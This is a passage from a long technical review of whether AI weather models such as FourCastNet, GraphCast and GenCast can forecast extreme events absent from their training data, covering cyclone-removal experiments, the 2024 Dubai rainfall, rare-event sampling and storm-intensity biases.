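The WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen ensembles missed fewer heat records than the raw IFS ensemble when checked against HRES-fc0, ERA5 or the stations. The corrected IFS missed the fewest against both gridded datasets. This measure does not count false alarms. The AI ensembles also had better Brier scores for record heat against HRES-fc0 and the stations, but not consistently against ERA5.

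Recalibration makes the choice of reference less important because it removes steady offsets between a forecast and the data used to score it. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, GraphCast generally beat HRES whether scored against ERA5 or ECMWF's analysis, though its advantage on temperature at short lead times was smaller against the analysis. Pangu-Weather's results were less stable, and when scored against the analysis, it beat HRES mainly on low-pressure and wind records.

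## Experiments that remove or add extreme events in training

Comparisons between AI and physics-based models depend on the score and the reference data. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by comparing versions of the same AI model trained on different data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this for tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons) in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They removed strong cyclones from the training data and tested whether the model could still forecast the strongest ones. It could do so only when the data still included strong cyclones from another ocean.

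The team, mostly from the University of Chicago and New York University, published this work in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on 20 May 2025, eleven months before the Geneva–Karlsruhe study. Some accounts misdate it to April 2026 because of a press release that Smart Cities Dive carried on 16 April 2026. The release promotes an article in *SIAM News*, a publication of the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics, in which Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues summarise the 2025 study without reporting new experiments. The article also seems to date from 2025, because its closing note describes a conference held that year as "earlier this year".

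### Five versions of one model

The team used FourCastNet, an AI weather model from the chip company NVIDIA that forecasts 20 atmospheric variables in six-hour steps. It was the first leading AI weather model that outsiders could train, and it takes much less computing power to train than GraphCast or Pangu-Weather. Each training run still took about a week on four graphics processors. The researchers had to train every version from scratch because a finished model has already been trained on the storms they wanted to remove.

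The team measured a cyclone's strength by its lowest air pressure at sea level, in hectopascals (hPa), with lower pressure meaning a stronger storm. The usual Category 1 to 5 scale is based on wind speed, so they chose rough pressure equivalents within ERA5. A pressure below 988 hPa stands for Category 3 or stronger, and a pressure below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours stands for Category 5.

The training data are snapshots of the whole globe. To remove strong cyclones, the researchers deleted every snapshot with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere between 30° S and 30° N, along with the two snapshots before it. This removed a quarter of the data.

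| Version | Snapshots missing from the 1979–2015 data | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None | Baseline |
| Random | A random quarter, but none with strong cyclones | Effect of having less data |
| No strong cyclones | All with Category 3–5 cyclones | Extrapolation from weaker storms |
| No western Pacific | Those with Category 3–5 cyclones in the western Pacific | Learning from other oceans |
| No North Atlantic | Those with Category 3–5 cyclones in the North Atlantic | Learning from other oceans |

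For each version, the team trained five networks from different random starting points, 25 in all. The test cases were 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018–2023, each forecast from 51 slightly different starting states. The forecasts started either a day before the cyclone passed 988 hPa or a day after.

### Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones

Hurricane Lee in 2023 shows the typical result. Its winds strengthened by 140 km/h in 24 hours, and its pressure in ERA5 fell to about 960 hPa. The full and random versions forecast this intensification fairly well, though about a day late, and almost all their forecasts went below 970 hPa. In every forecast from the version trained without strong cyclones, Lee weakened at first and then strengthened very slowly, and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days.

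The results for the other storms were similar. When forecasts started before the cyclone reached 988 hPa, the version trained without strong cyclones had some skill on the first day. After that, the forecast storm strengthened much more slowly, and its pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When forecasts started from a storm already stronger than any tropical cyclone in the training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. None of its forecasts reached the actual minimum pressure. A few reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

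The random version did about as well as the full one, so the smaller dataset cannot explain the failure. The version without strong cyclones matched the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the strongest cyclones. The usual average scores would therefore not have revealed the problem.

UChicago News' *AI is good at weather forecasting. Can it predict freak weather events?* quotes Sun as saying the model always predicts "only" a Category 2 hurricane. The paper describes the forecast for Lee as a moderate Category 3 storm, which better fits the paper's own pressure limits. Either forecast would dangerously underestimate a Category 5 storm.

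The forecaster's dilemma affects this test less than it affects the April study. The researchers chose the 20 cyclones because they became extreme, which may partly explain why even the full version forecast them as somewhat too weak. But all versions forecast the same storms and had the same training target and reference data, so the storms missing from training, rather than the selection of cyclones, caused the gap between them.

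### How deletion changes the remaining data

The gap may not measure an inability to extrapolate, because deleting the strong cyclones also biased the training data on weaker ones. Suppose the data contain 100 snapshots of cyclones at 992 hPa, and in 40 of them the cyclone's pressure falls below 988 hPa within the next 12 hours. The deletion removes those 40 snapshots and keeps the 60 in which the cyclone stayed weaker. A network that learned perfectly from the 60 would forecast that cyclones stop strengthening near 988 hPa, much as this one did.

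The remaining snapshots also include storms that had been stronger and were now weakening. The model may therefore have failed partly because it learned correctly from skewed data. No one has tested this inference from the design, and it applies less directly to storms that start well below 988 hPa. An ordinary training archive also has a strongest storm, but few cyclones come close to its intensity, and nobody has deleted a large group of storms because they kept strengthening.

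### Learning from another ocean

The versions that lacked strong cyclones in only one ocean did much better. Both forecast that the test storms in the affected ocean would strengthen, whether the forecast started early or late, and for many storms the forecast pressure fell well below 970 hPa. The version without strong western Pacific cyclones matched the full version on 3 of the 13 test storms there and did worse on the rest, possibly because its training data contained fewer strong storms.

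The western Pacific test is harder than the North Atlantic one. Western Pacific cyclones account for about 51% of the snapshots the team deleted for the version without any strong cyclones, and North Atlantic cyclones for only about 9%. The version without North Atlantic storms therefore kept most of the examples of strong cyclones, so the western Pacific result is better evidence that a network can learn from cyclones in other regions. That result is somewhat surprising, because the inputs implicitly show where on Earth a storm is.

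Winter storms outside the tropics did not help in the same way, although many of them have pressures below 988 hPa and they remained in all the training sets. Tropical cyclones draw their energy from condensing water vapour, and their winds rise steeply as the pressure falls. In mid-latitude storms, which draw energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, pressure and wind are much less closely linked. The network therefore needed examples in which many variables changed together as they do in a strong tropical cyclone, not just examples of low pressure.

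The team also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a basic physical relationship. Above the layer of air near the ground, the winds around a cyclone approximately satisfy

*g* × ∂*Z*/∂*r* = *V*² ÷ *r* + *f* × *V*

Here *V* is the wind speed around the centre, *r* is the distance from the centre, *Z* is the height at which the air has a given pressure, *g* is the strength of gravity, and *f* measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push from the pressure difference, and the right side is the outward effect of the curved path and the rotation.

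ERA5's cyclones satisfy this balance, but forecasts from both the full version and the version trained without strong cyclones break it within about 200 kilometres of the centre. Since the full version still forecast strong storms, breaking the balance cannot be the main reason the version without them failed. Sun and colleagues therefore doubt that building the balance into the network would be enough. UChicago News, by contrast, presents added mathematics and physics as the solution.

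### The Dubai rainfall of April 2024

Sun and Hassanzadeh also analysed, with other colleagues, a real event with no equal in the local training data, and this work inspired the cyclone experiment. On 16 April 2024, heavy rain flooded Dubai. The airport received 144 mm, about a year and a half's worth of rain, according to Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*. In ERA5, rainfall averaged over a 100-kilometre-wide square around the city peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours, compared with a maximum of 33 mm in 1979–2021.

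Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, examined how GraphCast, FuXi and ECMWF's AIFS forecast this rain. The table gives the peak 12-hour amounts.

| Forecast | Peak rain (mm) |
|---|---|
| GraphCast, 8 days ahead | over 40 |
| GraphCast, 5 days ahead | over 50 |
| AIFS, 5 days ahead | over 50 |
| FuXi, 5 days ahead | about 25 |
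| FuXi, 1 day ahead | 44 |

All three models exceeded the local maximum at some lead time, so none of them has a hard cap there. FuXi's low forecast five days ahead probably comes from smoothing, since it forecast 44 mm one day ahead. The researchers used ERA5 as the truth because the models learned from its rainfall data, although those data have known faults. They did not test a physics-based model, but they note that ECMWF's also forecast the event quite accurately.

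The paper distinguishes two ways a network could forecast such an event, which it calls extrapolation and translocation. In extrapolation, the network would learn from weaker storms near Dubai and extend the pattern to heavier rain. In translocation, it would learn from equally strong storms of the same kind in other places. Both are useful to a forecaster in Dubai, but only extrapolation would help with a storm stronger than any in the training data.

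The Dubai rain came from a type of low-pressure system common in the middle latitudes, and the archive contains many such storms to learn from between 20° and 50° N, with as much rain or more. Around Dubai, the southerly wind and the humidity each had precedents, but together they carried more moisture northward than in any earlier case there. Comparable amounts had occurred elsewhere.

The researchers also calculated how much GraphCast's and AIFS's rain forecasts for Dubai change in response to small changes in the inputs elsewhere. In a single six-hour step, inputs from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific had some effect. This is weak evidence for translocation, as the researchers partly acknowledge, because it measures which parts of the current weather affect a forecast rather than which past storms shaped the network. A simpler explanation for translocation is that GraphCast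 applies the same learned calculations everywhere, so training on a storm in one region changes its forecasts for all the others.

### Capping the rain in other places

In a stronger test, the researchers trained the finished GraphCast a little further on data from 2008–2017 that they had altered. They limited rain from similar storms outside the Dubai area to 30 mm in 12 hours, close to Dubai's old maximum, and left the data for Dubai itself unchanged. If GraphCast had learned only from local storms, this should have made no difference.

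The extra training lowered the Dubai forecast from over 50 mm of rain to slightly above 30 mm, but it did not damage the model in general. The altered model still forecast the storm's winds and pressure patterns correctly, and its average scores over 72 forecasts from 2024 barely changed. Its rain forecasts for the tropics, where the researchers had changed nothing, stayed much the same.

This shows that data from other regions strongly affect GraphCast's forecasts of Dubai's rain, but not that GraphCast would have failed if the strong storms had simply been missing. The altered data gave GraphCast many examples of very moist storms that produced only 30 mm, so a network that had learned a general link between moisture and rain would also have lowered its forecast. A version with the same extra training on unaltered rain would have been a better comparison than the original. Training from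 scratch without the strong storms would be closer to the cyclone experiment, but the team considered it too expensive.

The researchers also tested for extrapolation using the heaviest rain from similar storms anywhere between 20° and 50° N. They chose the five strongest cases from 2020–2023, each with about 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. These cases were rare but not new, since the archive included a storm with 126 mm. GraphCast's five-day forecasts reached only 30 to 60 mm.

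Sun and colleagues conclude that a model that has trouble with such rare events is unlikely to extrapolate beyond them. But they chose the five cases because of their outcomes, so even an ideal forecast of the average of the possible outcomes would have been too low. The exact location of rain is also hard to predict five days ahead, which widens the range of possible outcomes at any one point. Sun and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to smoothing, which they say may have hidden some ability to extrapolate.

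The Dubai storm was unprecedented only for its region, whereas the cyclone experiment removed strong tropical cyclones from the training data worldwide. This difference may explain why two University of Chicago accounts of the research seem to contradict each other. In May 2025, UChicago News reported that neural networks cannot forecast events beyond their training data. In October 2026, the Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth titled its account *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events*.

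### Local records and storms that are new everywhere

Like the Dubai study, the Geneva–Karlsruhe study defines novelty locally, so a record temperature may be common in another place or season. The cyclone experiment tests a kind of novelty that is much rarer in practice.

| | Geneva–Karlsruhe study | Cyclone experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Missing from training | Values beyond the local monthly record | Tropical cyclones of Category 3–5 |
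| Where they are missing | One grid cell in one calendar month | The whole tropics |
| What the researchers compared | AI models with HRES | One AI model with copies of itself |
| Number of models | Three AI models and HRES | One |
| Events | Heat, cold and wind over land | 20 cyclones |

A local temperature record may not be an unusual input for a global network. Climate scientists usually compare a temperature with past temperatures at the same place, but many AI models scale each variable by its average and spread over the whole globe. If the global average is 15 °C and the standard deviation is 20 °C, a January record of 14.1 °C enters the network as an ordinary value of about −0.05. Whether the situation is new to the network then depends on the wider weather pattern and on whether the network has learned from similar patterns elsewhere.

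GraphCast's forecasts in the April study were too cool for heat records at high latitudes, even though such temperatures are common in warmer places. A model that learned perfectly from other regions should have little trouble with most local records. Either this learning works only partly for heat, or the error has another cause, such as forecasting the average. The second explanation fits better with the AI ensembles that gave record heat about the right probability in 2022.

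The cyclone experiment therefore does not confirm the soft cap that Zhang and colleagues describe. FourCastNet failed when a whole class of storm was missing from training, whereas most events in their database may closely resemble others in the archive. A test could link the two studies by sorting the records by whether similar weather with equal or higher values had occurred anywhere in 1979–2017. If the models fail to extrapolate, their errors should be largest on records without such a counterpart, after allowing for how predictable each case was.

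Longer-range forecasts provide some evidence that having similar events in the training data matters. Messori and colleagues describe a study of cold spells in Europe and Asia that used FuXi-S2S, a model related to FuXi that forecasts several weeks ahead. The model forecast the cold spells skilfully three to four weeks in advance, further ahead than physics-based systems could, but did less well on one with an unusual weather pattern that had few parallels in its training data.

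It is also uncertain how far the cyclone result applies to newer models and other extremes. FourCastNet is older than the models in the April study, and the researchers tested only one type of extreme. They expect the same failure in other models that learn the same way. This is plausible, but they call it speculation and add that models may be able to learn some other extremes from weaker examples.

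### The claim about five simulated cases

If missing examples cause the failure, adding them to the training data is the obvious remedy. According to the April 2026 press release, "as few as five cases" of simulated extreme events can substantially improve an AI model's ability to predict gray swans (extreme events that are possible but absent from the training data).

The release does not name the model, the type of event or the size of the improvement. The *SIAM News* article, the cyclone study and the Dubai study report no such test. The closest evidence is the result on learning from another ocean, but the version trained without western Pacific cyclones still had about half of the strong-cyclone snapshots in its training data, far more than five cases. The claim may come from newer experiments, but no data supporting it have been published so far.

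Adding extremes to the training data is also difficult. Developers often give rare events more weight in training, but this cannot help with events that are missing from the data. They could insert artificial cyclones into snapshots of past weather, but each storm would have to fit the surrounding winds, or the network could learn impossible weather.

### Rare-event sampling guided by AI

A climate model can produce extremes that have not yet occurred, but a once-in-1,000-years heatwave appears on average only once in 1,000 simulated years. Researchers need many examples to study it. Rare-event sampling produces them faster by running many simulations side by side, pausing them at set times, copying those that seem to be heading towards the extreme and ending some of the others.

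The method gives each simulation a weight, which is its share of the total probability. Suppose 100 simulations each have a weight of 1%. If the computer splits a promising one into ten copies, each copy has a weight of 0.1%. If three of these copies and no other simulation end in an extreme heatwave, the estimated probability of such a heatwave is 0.3%.

It is hard to tell early which simulations are promising. For a heatwave that builds up within days, today's temperature is a poor guide to next week's. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) chose between simulations from PlaSim, a simplified climate model, by using an AI model to forecast how each would develop. They trained the AI model on 100 years of PlaSim output. PlaSim still calculated all the weather in the final results, so errors in the AI forecasts made the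 search less efficient but did not enter the simulated heatwaves.

The team tested the method on week-long heatwaves in France and the American Midwest, and checked it against 50,000 ordinary PlaSim simulations. With only 400 simulations, it gave accurate estimates for heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years. The same number of ordinary simulations gave reliable estimates only for heatwaves as rare as about once in 50 years. For 10,000-year heatwaves, the method produced examples more than 100 times as efficiently as ordinary simulation. The gain in precision of the probability estimates was smaller for France, where it peaked at a factor of 25 and fell to 10 for the rarest events.

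The AI model performed poorly when it had to produce the heatwaves on its own. In 50,000 simulated summers, it got both the average temperature and its variability wrong, and it was inaccurate even for heatwaves that occur every few decades. Such heatwaves were within the range of its 100 years of training data, so this is not a clean test of extrapolation. It does show that a model can be good enough to guide a search even if it is unreliable about how often extremes occur.

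The press release goes further and states that gray swans "can in fact be forecasted" by combining AI with physics-based models. Lancelin and colleagues showed, more narrowly, that their method can estimate how often heatwaves occur in a simplified climate model. They did not examine how well that model's rarest heatwaves match real ones. They proposed training AI weather models on the simulated extremes but did not try it. *Teaching AI weather models to forecast gray swan extreme events*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes the same combination of AI model, physics-based model and sampling method.

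In a related method, ensemble boosting, researchers pick an extreme event in an existing climate simulation, go back some days, and restart the model many times with tiny changes. Some of the new runs produce an even stronger event. Erich Fischer, who co-wrote the April study, has led work that used the method to explore unprecedented heatwaves. The basic method shows what could happen but not how likely it is, though newer versions use the weights from rare-event sampling to estimate probabilities. Using the new runs as training data is also only a proposal.

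### Altered storms and generated rainfall

Instead of searching through many simulations, researchers can calculate which small change would turn a past storm into a worse one. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, did this with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north across the Atlantic to Canada in 2022. They wanted an outcome like Hurricane Sandy, which turned west and struck the United States in 2012. Their program minimised

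(forecast − target)² + penalty for changing the starting state + penalty for a sudden jump in the first hour

The forecast and target here describe the storm's strength at one point off the American east coast. The researchers used NeuralGCM, Google's hybrid model, because a computer can work backwards through it to find how each starting value affects the result. They adjusted the starting state 1,000 times.

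The altered Fiona turned west like Sandy, and its pressure fell to 919 hPa, compared with 940 hPa for Sandy and 976 hPa in the unaltered forecast. The method gave similar results for four other Atlantic hurricanes. Hakim and Agrawal also describe how other researchers altered the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave until it was 3.7 °C hotter than the hottest of 75 ordinary forecasts.

The altered storm is possible according to the model but seems very unlikely. When the researchers made 1,000 random changes of similar size, no forecast came close to it. It also depended on a mass of high-altitude air about as cold as any in more than 60 years of balloon measurements for that time of year. The model's grid was too coarse to show a hurricane's core, and the unaltered forecast put Fiona's pressure about 40 hPa too high, so the exact strength of the altered storm means little. Hakim and Agrawal list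 training data as a possible use of such storms, but they did not train a model on them.

An AI model might also generate the missing extremes. Sun and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no generative model had yet produced physically realistic extremes beyond its own training data. Newer evidence from StormGen, a model that generates a storm's rainfall from beginning to end, is more encouraging (*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, 2026). Its developers trained it without the 96 storms that had the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey in 2017. StormGen still generated many storms in the excluded range, some of them close to the longest and most intense of those withheld.

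StormGen had an easier task than FourCastNet did in the cyclone experiment. Its developers gave it the first rainfall of each storm and set it to generate an extreme one, whereas FourCastNet had to predict from the weather alone that a cyclone would become extreme. A storm could also fall in the excluded range because its duration and intensity were both high, even if neither was unprecedented. The StormGen result shows that a network can generate rainfall beyond a boundary in its training data, but not that it can forecast when such rain will come.

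Developers who add extremes to a weather model's training data will also have to decide how many to include. Too many would make the network overestimate how common they are and give more false alarms. The weights from rare-event sampling could help correct for this, to the extent that the climate model is realistic. Storms altered by Hakim and Agrawal's method have no such weights, so developers would have to estimate their frequency another way. To measure false alarms, a fair test of any retrained model would have to include the many days when conditions looked dangerous but no extreme followed.

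## Evidence from individual heatwaves, storms and tropical cyclones

The April study scores each grid cell separately, so its errors do not show whether a forecast put a storm in the wrong place or made it too weak. Studies that follow individual weather systems can distinguish these two errors. They mostly find that AI models predict the positions of storms about as well as physics-based models, or better, but underestimate their winds.

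### A heatwave and a winter storm in 2021

Zhang, Zscheischler and Engelke, who co-wrote the April study, had already worked on case studies of this kind. *Validating Deep-Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (Pasche, Wider and colleagues, 2024) compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet. Like the April study, it scored HRES against HRES-fc0 and the AI models against ERA5.

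The study's first case was the Pacific Northwest heatwave of June 2021, which killed more than 1,400 people. The temperature reached 49.6 °C, beating Canada's national record by 4.6 °C. Across the worst-hit region, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models in forecasts up to 6.5 days ahead. In the same region in the summer of 2022, which had no extreme heatwave, the AI models did better than HRES.

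In forecasts made more than a week ahead, every model had much larger errors for the heatwave than for the summer of 2022. The AI models' errors were up to about three times as large, and those of HRES up to twice as large. These ratios come from only three days of heat, and the researchers advise interpreting them with caution.

The results were less clear at individual places. In the grid cells nearest Vancouver, Seattle and Portland, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather were about as accurate as HRES. HRES also had larger errors than these two models just after the peak, when the temperature fell sharply.

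The second case was the North American winter storm of February 2021, which cut off power and water in much of Texas. Here the researchers looked at wind chill, which describes how cold the air feels:

wind chill = 13.12 + 0.6215*T* − 11.37*v*^0.16 + 0.3965*T* × *v*^0.16

*T* is the temperature in °C and *v* the wind speed in km/h. At −10 °C with a wind of 30 km/h, the air feels like about −20 °C.

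In College Station, Texas, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather had substantially smaller errors than HRES at many lead times. None of the models forecast the coldest hours well, and FourCastNet's longer-range forecasts were sometimes off by more than 40 °C. Most of the error came from temperature rather than wind.

A third case was the humid heatwave in South Asia in April 2023. Heat is more dangerous in humid air, but none of the three AI models forecast humidity near the ground, so the researchers used humidity from a slightly higher level instead. With this substitute, the AI models underestimated the danger over Bangladesh by more than HRES did.

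### Why one event cannot settle the question

HRES did better on the heatwave and two of the AI models did better on the winter storm, so a researcher who studied only one of these events could have concluded that either approach was better, depending on the event. Adding more grid cells from the same event does not help much, because they all depend on the same large-scale weather pattern. In the July 2022 heatwave, rankings differed even between cities.

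The answer also depends on which models researchers compare. Another study of the February 2021 Texas freeze, described by Messori and colleagues, compared Aurora with GFS, the main American physics-based global model. Aurora matched GFS one day ahead but performed worse by day seven.

The choice of events can bias a case study in two directions. Picking events that turned out extreme favours models that exaggerate (the forecaster's dilemma). But Pasche and colleagues point out that some events may have become disasters partly because the official forecasts were poor and people were unprepared. Those forecasts came from physics-based models, so a list of famous disasters could make HRES look worse than it is.

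Case studies are more useful for seeing how forecasts fail. In the Texas storm, HRES forecasts that started badly tended to stay bad on the following days, while GraphCast and Pangu-Weather tended to miss the same days regardless of when their forecasts began. Pasche and colleagues suggest that AI models may be unable to produce some extreme conditions even at short notice, though the way the researchers filled gaps in the HRES forecasts may also have affected the pattern.

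AI models got the place and time right but not the strength in two other record-breaking events reviewed by Messori and colleagues. In December 2022, a cold front crossed the US High Plains and lowered temperatures by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, AI models predicted the front's timing and position better than the operational physics-based models, which moved it too slowly, but the AI models made the temperature contrast too gradual. In July 2021, GraphCast located the record rain in Henan province, China, better than HRES did but forecast too little of it.

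### Storm Ciarán

Storm Ciarán is the best-documented example of this split for wind. It hit north-western Europe on 2 November 2023, killed at least 16 people and left about 1.2 million French households without electricity. In *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?*, Charlton-Perez, Dacre and colleagues (2024) compared four AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and two versions of FourCastNet) with six physics-based forecasts, all started two days before the peak.

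| | Lowest pressure (hPa) | Peak wind (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's operational analysis | 954 | 34 |
| ERA5 | 954 | 30 |
| Physics-based forecasts | 950–953 | 30–40 (HRES: 36) |
| AI forecasts | 951–955 | 25–26 |

All the models forecast the storm's path and pressure well. The pressure was the lowest recorded in England during a November storm, so the AI models were able to forecast a local record for pressure. But their peak winds were 8 to 9 m/s below those in the operational analysis and 4 to 5 m/s below those in ERA5.

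The strongest winds were in a narrow band south-west of the storm's centre, where the pressure changed most steeply. Slightly blurring a pressure map hardly changes its lowest value, but it reduces the steepest slopes, and the wind depends on those slopes. The AI models also blurred the sharp temperature contrast along one of the storm's fronts.

Coarse training data can explain only part of the AI models' low bias in wind speed. ERA5 itself had winds of 30 m/s, and physics-based forecasts made with the ERA5 system did not have this bias. Several of the other physics-based models also had grids of 20 to 27 kilometres, similar to those of the AI models.

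### A winter of mid-latitude cyclones

Much of the same team then tested whether Ciarán was typical. In *Northern Hemisphere Midlatitude Cyclone Intensity Biases in Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*, Dacre, Charlton-Perez and colleagues (2026) tracked 1,008 storms between October 2023 and March 2024. They compared HRES with seven AI models, including GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi, Aurora and ECMWF's AIFS. A computer program identified each storm by the rotation of its winds and matched it to the same storm in the forecasts.

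Most of the AI models placed the storms about as accurately as HRES, and AIFS and FuXi were more accurate four to eight days ahead. The AI models' peak winds were too weak at every lead time, including the first six hours, whereas HRES had no bias. Even the better AI models' winds were 1 to 1.5 m/s too weak when measured against ERA5, which has a similar grid and supplied most of their training data. Damage rises with roughly the cube of wind speed, so forecasting 24 m/s for a 25 m/s wind underestimates the damage by about 12%.

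The AI forecasts also overestimated storm pressure. By day ten the error was just under 5 hPa for GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, AIFS and the newer FourCastNet, and about 10 hPa for the other three. The error was the same against both reference datasets, so the finer grid of the operational analysis cannot explain it. FuXi's wind error doubled at day five, when the model switches from its first network to its second.

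The forecaster's dilemma is a weaker objection here than in the April study, because the researchers included storms of all strengths. But a forecast of the average will still understate the peak wind, in ordinary storms as well as extreme ones. Suppose a narrow band of 34 m/s wind, with 20 m/s on either side, is equally likely to pass over either of two neighbouring areas. The average forecast is 27 m/s for both. That is the right average for each area, but the strongest wind on the forecast map is 7 m/s too low.

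Averaging should matter less as the storm gets closer and its position becomes more certain. But the AI models' winds were already about 1 m/s too weak six hours into the forecast, which suggests that something else contributes. The starting data may be one cause, since the AI forecasts began from ERA5 and HRES began from its own finer analysis. Dacre and colleagues acknowledge that this gave HRES an advantage in the first day or so.

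### 178 tropical cyclones

Ensembles can test the averaging explanation because each member shows one possible storm instead of an average. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested three AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones that reached hurricane strength. The team comes mainly from the insurance company AXA and the French research institute INRIA.

The tests on 125 storms from 2021–2023 covered GenCast and FourCastNet 3, both trained only on ERA5. The tests on 53 storms from 2025 covered FGN (WeatherNext 2) and the operational GenCast, which had extra training on HRES-fc0. The 2025 storms fall outside the year FGN's developers had used, and they allow a comparison with an IFS ensemble on the finer 9-kilometre grid.

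Each ensemble gives up to 50 possible positions for a storm at a given time. The researchers turned these into a smooth map of probability density, *p*, and looked up its value where the storm really was:

track score = −average of ln *p*(observed position)

Lower scores are better. An ensemble does badly if its members are in the wrong place or so scattered that they give the true position little probability.

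| Comparison on 41 storms from 2025 | Share of storms |
|---|---|
| FGN better than the IFS ensemble | about 90% |
| GenCast better than the IFS ensemble | 78% |
| FGN better than GenCast | 61% |

The average scores were 12.13 for FGN and 13.06 for the IFS ensemble. Because the score is a logarithm, FGN typically gave the true position about 2.5 times as much probability density as the IFS ensemble did. In the 2021–2023 test, GenCast beat the IFS ensemble on 68% of storms, by a much smaller average margin.

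The track scores leave out 12 of the 53 storms from 2025 because at least one ensemble had too few members with a recognisable cyclone. They also exclude any member in which the storm never formed. Excluding those members probably did not create FGN's lead, since 79% of its members contained the storm, compared with 66% for the IFS ensemble. But the test includes only cyclones that occurred, so it does not measure how often each system forecasts a cyclone that never forms.

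FGN also located the areas of strongest wind and lowest pressure better than the IFS ensemble. But both FGN and GenCast underestimated peak winds at short and intermediate lead times. The IFS ensemble's average error was below 10% in either direction. Chalumeau and colleagues took each member's peak wind before averaging, so the blurring in the two-area example cannot explain the underestimate.

Selection might explain some of the gap from the reference. All 178 storms became hurricanes or the equivalent, so even a perfect ensemble would include members in which they stayed weaker. But the same selection applied to the IFS ensemble, which was still closer to the reference. The AI models' storms had winds and pressures closer to those in ERA5, their main training data, than to those in HRES-fc0. The authors take this as a sign that the original training still influences the models, but they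 did not test this by training a model differently.

The weak storms still showed the pattern seen in real cyclones, where lower pressure goes with stronger wind. Chalumeau and colleagues ranked the simulated storms by pressure and by wind and found a correlation of −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 in HRES-fc0.

### Why intensity is hard for global models

The strongest winds in a tropical cyclone blow in a narrow ring around its eye. Suppose the wind blows at 60 m/s in a 10-kilometre-wide strip of a 30-kilometre grid cell and at 40 m/s in the rest. The average for the cell is 47 m/s, so even a perfect forecast on that grid would be 13 m/s below the peak. Physics-based global models have this problem too, so weather services also use regional models with finer grids around the storm.

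Google's researchers say that a single physics-based model rarely excels at forecasting both a tropical cyclone's track and its intensity, because of the approximations that make it fast enough to use (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). The track depends mostly on winds across a large region, which a coarse grid can represent. Intensity depends on processes near the eye and on heat drawn from the ocean, which most AI weather models do not forecast.

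AI models are also at a disadvantage because they are trained on ERA5, which makes tropical cyclones too weak. A network that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would still underestimate their winds. Scoring against ERA5 hides this error. Messori and colleagues cite work in which conclusions about cyclone intensity reversed when researchers switched from ERA5 to observed storm records.

*TCBench* (Gomez, Ganesh S. and colleagues, 2026) compares AI and physics-based forecasts of storms from 2023, up to five days ahead, with IBTrACS, an international archive of observed cyclone positions and strengths. At short lead times, most models forecast intensity less accurately than two simple methods, one of which assumes the storm's strength will not change. From about three days ahead, nearly all the models did better than these methods.

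### Models trained on observed cyclones

The clear exception was Google DeepMind's cyclone model, a version of WeatherNext 2 that was also trained on records of observed cyclones. It had the best intensity forecasts in the benchmark and the smallest track errors at most lead times. GenCast, which had no such training, matched the IFS ensemble on tracks but forecast intensity less accurately than the cyclone model.

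Correcting a forecast afterwards can also help. Gomez and colleagues trained a second, smaller model to estimate a cyclone's real strength from Pangu-Weather's output. The corrected forecasts were as good as or better than those of much more sophisticated systems. They had some unfair advantage, because Pangu-Weather started from ERA5, which is not available in real time.

These two systems were also the best at predicting rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots (about 15 m/s) in 24 hours. Most of the other models had little or no skill at this. However, each model was scored only on cases where it had produced a storm to compare with the observations, so the models were not all scored on the same cases. Only AIFS produced a storm in more than half of the cases.

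Google DeepMind published an evaluation of its tropical cyclone model in *Nature* in August 2026. According to the abstract, quoted in Human Progress' *AI Extends Lead Time for Global Tropical Cyclone Forecasts*, the model's forecasts of track, intensity and size in 2023–2025 were on average at least a day ahead of those from leading operational models, so its three-day forecasts were about as accurate as their two-day ones. The abstract, as quoted in earthstuff's *WeatherNext*, also concludes that coarse atmospheric data contain more information about intensity than scientists had recognised.

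That conclusion fits the TCBench results. A coarse grid cannot show the narrow ring of wind, but the surrounding weather still indicates much about the storm's strength. A network can learn this relationship if its training data include the observed strength.

### The model at the US National Hurricane Center

The National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues the official American forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. Its science officer, Wallace Hogsett, told the National Weather Service that the centre tested the new AI models with partners before it began using them as guidance during the 2025 season. The official forecasts are therefore partly based on AI, so they do not provide a purely physics-based comparison.

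Google DeepMind's model ranked first among the models for both track and intensity forecasts in the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific in the 2025 hurricane season, according to preliminary figures in Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025). Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami compared it with GFS over 13 storms, TechSpot reported. Its average track error five days ahead was 165 nautical miles (306 kilometres), compared with 360 (667 kilometres) for GFS.

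The National Hurricane Center's more cautious verification report found that the model was slightly better than the official track forecasts at short range, and that the official forecasts beat most other models. Intensity was harder to forecast than track, and the official intensity errors were above their five-year average, mainly because many storms intensified rapidly. Three Atlantic hurricanes reached Category 5 that season. Forecasters still predicted rapid intensification better than the models that guided them.

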